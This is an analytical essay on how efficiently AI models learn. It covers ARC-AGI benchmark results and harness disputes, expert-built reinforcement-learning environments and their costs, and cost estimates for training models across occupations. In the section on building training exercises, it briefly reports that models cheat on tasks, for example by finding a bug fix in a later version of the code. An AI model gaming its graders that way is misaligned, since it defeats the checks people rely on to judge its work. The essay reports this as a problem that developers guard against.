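Model size is a plausible guess, but no one has yet tested it by giving the same practice to models ranging from a billion to a trillion parameters. The largest model in Hu and colleagues' comparison had 32 billion parameters, while Surge's had 122 billion and a trillion. Larger models know more, so they have more knowledge to apply when their working habits improve. But among the models Hu and colleagues compared, the larger ones improved mainly in the trained domain and didn't transfer better.

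Breadth of practice has better support. The weak or negative results mostly come from practice in a single field or environment, such as 40,000 mathematics problems or one household simulator, whereas Surge's office tasks came from 27 categories. Mechanize would expect this pattern, but the effect of breadth hasn't had a clean test either. Meng and colleagues trained on one category at a time and judged afterwards which categories were broad. A better experiment would give one copy of a model 1,000 tasks of a single kind and another copy 1,000 tasks of a hundred kinds.

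The kind of skill best explains what carries over. Running a test before finishing and rereading the instructions are useful in both software and office work, and these habits carried over. Hu and colleagues tested medicine and law largely with questions that a model answers in a single response, which depend more on knowledge than on checking. This pattern matches Thorndike and Woodworth's finding that practice carries over between tasks with shared elements.

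If that is right, it gives a rough idea of t, the share of examples that earlier training saves in a new domain. Suppose, for illustration, that learning a domain from scratch takes 100,000 examples, of which 40,000 teach general working habits and 60,000 teach the subject itself. A model needs to learn the habits only once, so every later domain needs 60,000 examples, a constant saving of 40%. For the savings to grow with practice, as Mechanize hopes, the number of subject-specific examples would have to shrink as well.

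Like most studies of cognitive training in people, these experiments tested how well the learner performed in a new domain, not how quickly it could then learn that domain. Surge could test learning speed with models it already has, by training both the office-trained model and the original on the same coding tasks and counting how many tasks each needs to reach a given score. If the office-trained model started with a higher score but improved no faster, the office training would not have made it a better learner.

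## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games: learning something new in one session

François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks come closer to measuring how quickly a system learns something new. They consist of puzzles and games that should be new to everyone who tries them, and researchers give the same ones to people and machines.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His own measure divides what a system achieves by the help it had. Leaving out some weights, the formula is

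intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of [skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)].

The scope is the range of tasks the measure covers, and Chollet was mainly interested in tasks that people can learn. Priors are what the system knew about a task before it began. Experience is the new and useful information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples teach directly. A driving test in a foreign city is more difficult in this sense than one on the streets where the learner practised.

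Chollet defined these quantities through the shortest computer program that solves the task, and expressed each as a share of that program's length. Suppose two systems both master a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first started with 0.1 of the solution and received 0.15 in training, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.15) = 2. The second started with 0.6 and received 0.4, so it scores 0.5/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. Both would get the same mark on an exam, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure.

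There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the measure for a real system. A benchmark can approximate it by requiring only knowledge that small children have and giving every test-taker the same few examples. Such a benchmark can also test the learning account. If Sutskever and Patel are right that models rely on enormous amounts of training while people rely on learning quickly, models should do badly on it even if they beat people in exams.

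The measure counts pretraining as prior knowledge only where it helps with the task, so trillions of training tokens about tax law and chemistry don't count against a model in a puzzle about coloured squares. The benchmarks therefore test how efficiently a model learns within a session, but can't show how efficiently it learned in training.

### Two sets of puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released with his 2019 paper, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, counting and shapes. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

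Language models made little progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet wrote that scores had risen from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a surprising and important advance and said everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

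ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the earlier set. At its launch, eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* listed scores of 0.0 percent for Claude 3.7 and 1.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By December, ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit that runs the benchmarks, had verified 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that frontier models were passing existing benchmarks easily.

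Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued in *ARC Prize 2025* that the models' reasoning was still limited by "knowledge coverage". They thought a company could reliably automate a field if the model had seen enough material about it in pretraining and a program could check the answers. Part of their evidence came from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet Gemini's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits, so the model had probably seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material in training.

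A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. The test puzzles are then no longer truly new to the model, even if no one has leaked them. Chollet and his co-authors couldn't tell how much this had helped, or whether developers had done it on purpose.

Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights and no pretraining, solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles by training on the examples from one puzzle at a time. Chollet and colleagues claimed that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge the way AI reasoning is. That seems too generous to people, since much of a chess master's skill consists of recognizing familiar patterns.

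### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 25 public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nothing moves until the player acts, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one public game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another pours paint from it, and that the goal is to copy a small picture in the corner.

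The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They also tested the games for similarity, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random key presses should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although the designers were less strict about the tutorials.

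At a test centre in San Francisco, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this rule, so up to eight of the ten people may have failed to finish a game that qualified. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent.

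### Scoring by actions

A player who presses every key in every position may eventually win without understanding anything. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts actions. To get the human baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the first-time players who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle one. If that person took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

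If the human baseline is 20 actions and the AI needs 32, h/a is 0.625 and the level score is 0.625², or about 39 percent. Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. The 1.15 limits the reward for using fewer actions than the baseline. The formula as printed squares this limit too, which would allow a score of 132 percent, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent. The discrepancy affects only levels where the AI beats the baseline.

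Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, which makes 15 in all. If the AI in this example completed the first two levels at human pace, took 32 actions on the third and then got stuck, its score for the game would be

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.39) / 15 = 28 percent.

A game score can't exceed the weighted share of completed levels, which would be 6/15 or 40 percent here, so a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the easy ones. ARC Prize stops a model after it takes five times as many actions as a human. The total score is the average over all games.

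A model would score roughly 62.7 percent if it finished every level with about 26 percent more actions than the human baseline, or if it matched people on most levels and never finished the rest. The total is therefore not the percentage of games the model won.

ARC Prize changed the human baseline soon after launching ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players, which made the comparison harsher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent under the old rules and 0.50 percent under the new ones.

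### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent

The table gives scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, all with its official harness.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined 160 replays to see why the models of the time failed. Researchers used AI tools to find recurring mistakes, then checked the findings by hand. Most often, a model saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step which key turns the bucket and had seen paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan.

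Models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. This is a kind of negative transfer, since the mistake came from the model's existing knowledge rather than a gap in it.

The third kind of failure was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept using this theory and made no progress.

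ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong explanation too quickly, whereas GPT-5.5 often proposed the right one but didn't stick with it. In one game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went back to suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

### What the harness throws away

OpenAI's researchers blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the test setup. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about forty pictures.

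In July, OpenAI tried two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this result with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5 got that score on the private games, which are harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the private ones. If the new settings had raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would have reached about 22 percent on the private games, a large improvement but still below Opus 5's score.

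ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In earlier tests, researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 using three public games. It raised the model's score on another game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on a further unfamiliar game the score stayed at 0. Much of the skill evidently came from software that people had written for certain kinds of game.

In his reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, if the company reports the settings and the cost.

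That seems right. Human players don't forget their plan after every move, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair. The official harness still tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which an assistant will need to do well on a job that lasts for weeks.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the common one, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The company's customers can choose how much Astra reasons, and ARC Prize tested every setting on the private games:

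| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. In the top row, the score rose by more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, which is puzzling because the model should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. The way the harness handled the history may therefore have helped at least as much as preserving hidden reasoning did, but ARC Prize's figures don't separate the effects of the two features.

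The comparison with people also comes from a run with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 percent. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and averaged 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed each level. It excludes everyone who gave up, so it is a higher standard than the average tester.

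### Efficient learning within a session

If the games were new to Astra, these results are strong evidence that a model can learn new rules in one session with as little trial and error as people need. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to continue to use actions more efficiently than AI, even on games that both could finish.

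Astra's notes also look like those of a player who understands the rules. In a game with adjustable arms, it recorded each control's position and plans such as extending one arm to length 3 before retracting another to length 2. In a separate test that let it run its own code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for fighting the guards, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The people in the study had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't use that test in its human comparison.

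Some of Astra's lead over the human testers may reflect the scoring and the testers' incentives. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can consider hundreds of possibilities between moves without lowering its score. The human testers earned their bonus for finishing games, not for saving moves, so pressing a key to see what happened was often their quickest option.

Despite its efficiency, Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. The price will probably fall, and it matters less for the slow-learning explanation, which is about how much experience a system needs.

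### Practice on similar games

The evidence would be much weaker if Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, and ARC Prize doesn't report whether it had. OpenAI could have given it such practice, since ARC Prize previewed the format in summer 2025, released 25 games in March 2026 and described the design rules in detail. Such practice can help a lot. For example, Meng and colleagues' small model became much better at FrozenLake by practising other games.

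The private games have mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so memorising the public games wouldn't be enough. But a model could learn habits from practice that would help with almost any game in this format, such as trying each key once, noting what changes and expecting the second level to add a new rule. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this kind of learning domain-specific overfitting and says ARC Prize will discount it on the official leaderboard as far as possible. To do that, ARC Prize has to know what a company trained its model on, and companies seldom publish this.

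OpenAI has pointed to games outside the benchmark, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* and won a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. *Pokémon* is poor evidence of quick learning. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, argued in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025) that models have already read about it, so nobody can tell learning from recall. The card game is better evidence, although it is the sequel to a popular game with plenty of strategy guides.

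If Astra did practise on similar games, its result would support the idea that reasoning depends on knowledge coverage, because small puzzle games would be another field that developers have covered, like programming and mathematics. Under Chollet's formula, the same skill would also count as less intelligence, because Astra would have had more prior knowledge. If it didn't practise on similar games, the idea is now out of date, since ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to remove every field-specific advantage.

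In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Astra's results don't directly contradict this, because the ARC-AGI-3 paper attributes progress on the earlier puzzles to reasoning at test time, not pretraining. But Chollet and his colleagues went further in January 2026, writing that machines capable of the kind of highly efficient adaptation that leads to new paradigms were still science fiction. Eight months later, in a report that Chollet had reviewed before publication, ARC Prize described Astra as a step change in frontier models' capabilities and as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

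Even if the less flattering explanation is right, Astra had to discover the rules of each private game from a modest number of moves, which models in May could hardly do at all. Whatever its training, it can now pick up new rules quickly within this kind of game. To find out how far that ability extends, someone would have to build games in a different format after a model's training had finished, perhaps with sound or with several players moving at once. Both people and the model would then be tested on them for the first time.

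### Small games and open-ended work

ARC Prize refuses to call Astra AGI, consistent with its announcement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its stated reason is that the games have fixed rules, a narrow format and definite goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a level visibly ends when the player wins. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

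Few jobs are like these games. Patel's biologist may not find out for months, if ever, whether she classified a cell correctly. An employee who experiments on a customer can't start over, as a player can by resetting the level. Someone learning a job must also work out which of the many things happening around them matter, whereas everything in an ARC-AGI-3 game fits on a small grid.

Despite this argument, the result should still have some value. In its May analysis, ARC Prize wrote that agents in real workplaces would often fail in exactly the ways GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed at the games, because both the games and workplace tasks require forming a theory, testing it and correcting it. If failure at the games suggested that agents would struggle with office work, success must be at least a little encouraging. According to Semafor, Chollet had said in spring 2026 that any rapid improvement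 in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

Direct evidence about Astra's work would be more useful than either argument, but OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from economically valuable tasks, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that a more intelligent model isn't always more useful.

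With the Provider Adapter, ARC-AGI-3 can measure almost no further progress. ARC Prize is considering how a successor could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, already refer to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Innovation will be harder to score than a game, because an inventor doesn't know in advance what will count as success, and ten members of the public can't provide a baseline for an invention nobody has made.

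## Programming, computer use and office work: adding one domain at a time

GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it. AI companies seldom leave a model to learn paid work that way. They choose the jobs they want it to do, hire people who know those jobs to write exercises, and train the model on the exercises before releasing it. They are acting as if missing domain knowledge is what limits the model, and their spending on exercises gives a rough idea of what adding a domain costs.

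### From a job to a set of exercises

Suppose a company wants a model to prepare spreadsheets for analysts. To build the training environment, engineers copy all or part of Excel, depending on the job, and add realistic data. Experts then write tasks, each with an instruction and a grader that scores the result. If the instruction is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, the grader compares the model's table with a correct one. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this field for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that one copied office program can be used for hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains just one.

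Many office tasks have no single right answer. For these an expert writes a rubric, a list of points that a good answer has to cover, and a person or another model marks the attempts against it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe lawyers writing the legal tasks and doctors the medical ones, on contracts that typically last at least three months. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

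The model then practises on tasks that should be neither too hard nor too easy for it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted it to solve a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70 percent. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, and a second expert may have to check by solving it without seeing the answer. The interviewees' main worry was cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a program may find the fix in a later version of the same code. A grader needs many revisions before it rewards only genuine solutions.

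El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, described one such effort, which OpenAI code-named Project Mercury. More than 100 former investment bankers were paid $150 an hour to build financial models of restructurings and stock-market flotations. They were expected to submit one model a week with a plainly worded prompt, following industry conventions down to margin widths and italicized percentages. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems. A new analyst would probably learn to italicize percentages from one or two marked-up drafts.

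Staffing firms such as Mercor and Surge find many of these experts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel points to their job listings, which include turning old documents into polished Word files and, for lawyers, writing realistic merger reviews. He thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

Programming is an exception, because AI developers can produce most of its tasks automatically. Programmers had already spent years recording problems, solutions and tests together for their own use. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, was built from 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 public programs. The process keeps changes that fixed a well-described problem and came with tests, and a language model works out how to install each program. A task qualifies only if at least one test fails before the human programmer's fix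 and all the failing tests pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5 percent of the original changes. Another method, SWE-smith, has a model put new bugs into working code. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main public archive of code.

Bankers keep no comparable public archive. In Davidson's terms, programming already had quantity and coverage, so developers can now spend their money on quality. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that unit tests can't detect which of the many passing solutions are better engineered. Office work mostly lacks coverage, as in Davidson's Excel example.

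### What the companies pay

Barber and Denain collected these prices. The first comes from SemiAnalysis, the second from one interviewee and the last from Mechanize.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | $2,400 |

In rare cases, a complex software task cost $20,000. Buyers who want exclusive use of a task pay four to five times as much. Training a model on a task costs more than the task itself, and a bad task wastes the computing power used for training, so saving money on writing the task makes little sense.

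The sums have grown quickly. Mercor started as a hiring platform. In February 2026 it was paying its more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A few months later, Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* put the figure at more than $4 million a day and annualised revenue at $2 billion, of which contractors get 60 to 70 percent. These figures roughly agree, since 65 percent of $2 billion a year is about $3.6 million a day. Sacra, a firm that estimates the revenues of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $3 billion by the end of October. That figure projects a recent month's revenue over a year; actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. Kourabi and Patel thought Surge's revenue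 was close to $1 billion a year in January.

许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts, puts the big laboratories' data budgets for 2026 above $10 billion and says the best software-engineering tasks now sell for five figures. Those budgets are still modest next to the cost of computing. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

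Money doesn't guarantee good tasks, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, because somebody has to check their work, keep them motivated and make sure they aren't using a language model to write the tasks. A researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful for training.

### Why computer use trailed programming

Computer use means operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It advanced much more slowly than programming, even though it should suit RLVR well because success is easy to check, for example by confirming that an online order contains the right item.

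In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. He calls this being "grindable". To practise programming, a thousand copies of a model can each take an identical copy of the same code and try to add the same missing feature. If a thousand copies try to buy the same book on Amazon, the company will notice and block them, and whatever they do buy changes the stock for the next attempt. Hence the copied websites. Many other kinds of work can't be copied at all:

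| Work | Records to learn from | Check | Thousands of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Plentiful | Unit tests | Cheap |
| Ordering from a website | Few recordings of people clicking | The final order | Only in a copy of the site |
| Building a financial model | Finished files, few records of the steps | Reference file or rubric | Cheap once the task exists |
| Winning a court case | Filings and judgments | The verdict, perhaps years later | Impossible |

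Repeated attempts quickly become expensive in science. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a single biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 experiments would cost $32,000, whereas 64 attempts at a coding task cost very little.

Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges other reasons for the lag. Models see far less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. So we can't conclude from slow progress before the copies existed that repeatability was the obstacle. If his argument is right, computer use should have sped up once developers had copies to practise on, and checking that would be a better test.

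In July 2025, before most of this spending, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared models' time horizons in different domains. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The best models had time horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes on OSWorld, a test of computer use. METR thought poor tools might partly explain the OSWorld result.

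Models have since nearly mastered such short tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent on a checked version of that test and the best system at 90.2 percent. The harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that span several programs and involve realistic documents. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

Epoch AI explains that OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Full completion is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. The two can differ a great deal:

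| System | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |

The first row comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), and the GPT scores from OpenAI. The other two are on a leaderboard run by Steel.dev, which sells tools for AI agents. All the developers tested their own systems, under different conditions. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used only tasks that run offline, so the order of the rows is weak evidence of which system is better.

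Fable 5.1 completed 41.7 percent of the tasks and passed an average of 77.9 percent of the checkpoints across all tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, it therefore passed about 62 percent of the checkpoints on average ((77.9 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7) = 0.62). An employer might find a tax form that is 62 percent right worse than no form. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure that OSWorld 2.0's designers analysed, including losing track of a requirement, forgetting something seen earlier and not checking the result. Surge's researchers found similar failures in Kimi's coding before they trained it.

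If Fable 5.1 fully completes about 42 percent of tasks that typically take a person 1.6 hours, its time horizon in computer use may be around an hour. That would be about thirty times METR's figure from fourteen months earlier. The tests differ and Anthropic altered the second, so the true factor could easily be half or twice that. Still, computer use seems to have advanced at least as fast as programming did, and it did so while companies were buying copied software in bulk. OpenAI alone had bought copies of hundreds of websites by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel.

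This fits the argument about repeatability fairly well, but the models' vision and tools also improved over the same period, and nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes. Programming also remains ahead, judging by Kimi K2.7 Code's results on the much longer SWE-Marathon tasks.

The result fits both accounts. Developers identified a missing domain and paid for practice material, and the models improved, as Douglas and Bricken would have predicted. But people can learn to shop online without repeating the same checkout a thousand times. Repetition matters so much only because the models learn so little from each attempt, and developers can't buy that kind of repeated practice for events such as elections.

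Dwarkesh Patel expects that AI systems will soon be able to write good copies of software themselves, and that writing them will also be useful coding practice. Progress in programming would then make practice in computer use cheaper, even if a model's coding skill did not transfer to computer use. An added domain would still take n(1 − t) examples, but each would cost less.

### How even the models' abilities are

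METR found that the models' time horizons differed more than a hundredfold between domains. But the horizon was doubling every two to six months in most domains, so the models were improving at many kinds of work at once.

Test scores show the same pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a general factor in AI models like the one psychologists find in people. A single number for each model accounted for roughly half of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. Models that did well in mathematics generally also did well in programming and science.

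Scores in different domains can correlate even if the models have no single underlying ability that serves every domain. Suppose that learning to read X-rays doesn't help a model draft contracts, or vice versa. If every developer buys more training material for both each year, newer models will beat older ones at both, and the scores will correlate almost perfectly. Burnham raised this possibility himself. Larger models and better pretraining text would also raise many scores at once, whether or not the expert tasks helped.

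Comparing models of the same age from different companies gets around some of this, because the companies buy different data. The second pattern Burnham found, "Claudiness", was that Anthropic's models were good at acting as agents for their overall level, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. That agrees with Kourabi and Patel's description of Anthropic as a company that concentrated on code. In February 2026, Chetan Rane of Scale AI, another data supplier, said that models from different laboratories were diverging much more than a year earlier, as some laboratories pursued coding and others pursued business or consumer uses (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). What each company buys evidently matters more than it would if one shared ability explained everything, although purchases don't have to explain the whole of the general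 factor.

Tests that use tasks from actual occupations are closer to what employers want to know. OpenAI's GDPval has over 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, written with experts who average 14 years' experience. The tasks include filing a tax return for an invented person and preparing slides for a resort. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's and judge whether it is better, worse or equally good. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 was the leading model in January 2026, and that experts preferred its work or rated it equal about 71 percent of the time.

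A 71 percent average across 44 occupations could come from 71 percent in each, or from perfect work in 31 and useless work in 13. It also does not mean that the model could do 71 percent of anyone's job. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and Kourabi and Patel think the selection leans towards unusually specific digital work. They add that OpenAI found experts worked faster and more cheaply with a model's help, which is not the same as replacing them. Patel, the podcaster, also objects to comparisons with a typical professional because the best people in a field produce a disproportionate share of its value. A model that equals the median may therefore be worth much less than one would expect from its score.

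Agents' Last Exam, a newer test, has more than 1,000 tasks in 55 professional subfields. Agents work in the real software, and the test compares their output with hidden reference work. Scores for each subfield would show how evenly a model performs across them. If a model scored low in a subfield that suppliers had barely covered but high in those they had covered heavily, that would suggest the companies are buying general ability one domain at a time.

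### What the main occupations would cost

The published prices allow a rough estimate of what it would take to give a model practice in the main computer-based occupations.

A reasonable minimum for the number of occupations is the 44 in GDPval. The US government's classification has 867, and if people do about half of those mainly at a computer, the maximum is around 400. For tasks per occupation, the low figure is Surge's 1,700 coding tasks, which clearly improved a strong model, and the high figure is DeepSeek's roughly 25,000. The middle figure of 5,000 is what a hundred bankers on Project Mercury would deliver in 50 weeks. Task prices and computing costs come from Barber and Denain. Each occupation also needs software replicas, and the estimate assumes between five simple ones and 20 detailed ones.

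| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 44 | 200 | 400 |
| Tasks per occupation | 1,700 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Price per task | $200 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| All tasks | $15 million | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Copied software | $4 million | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing power | $180 million | $2.4 billion | $24 billion |
| Total | $0.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $46 billion |

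The time depends mainly on how many experts work at once. If 30,000 experts, about as many as Mercor had in early 2026, each finished one task a week, the low case would take less than three weeks, the middle case eight months and the high case a little over six years. Recruiting and checking people would probably stretch the low case to a few months. Training and testing would add more time. The tasks can be reused for each new model, but the computing has to be paid for again.

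Dwarkesh Patel puts the yearly pay of the world's knowledge workers in the tens of trillions of dollars, so even the high case of $46 billion costs less than half a percent of one year's pay. Bricken's five-year forecast looks affordable on these numbers.

But the middle estimate is hard to reconcile with the laboratories' data budgets for 2026, which are more than eight times the $1.2 billion it allows for tasks and software. If 5,000 tasks covered an occupation, companies should have covered most office work by now, and the scores on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that they haven't. Some of the money went on duplicates, since rivals buy separately and often pay extra for exclusive use, and some went on more programming tasks, where demand is highest. The remaining explanation is that 5,000 tasks give a model a useful introduction to an occupation but nothing like mastery. Programming has had tens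 of thousands of tasks plus an enormous public archive, and companies are still buying more.

So the table shows the price of practice in each occupation, but that practice may not lead to competence. The table also leaves out knowledge that belongs to a single employer, which no supplier can sell.

### Patel's dilemma

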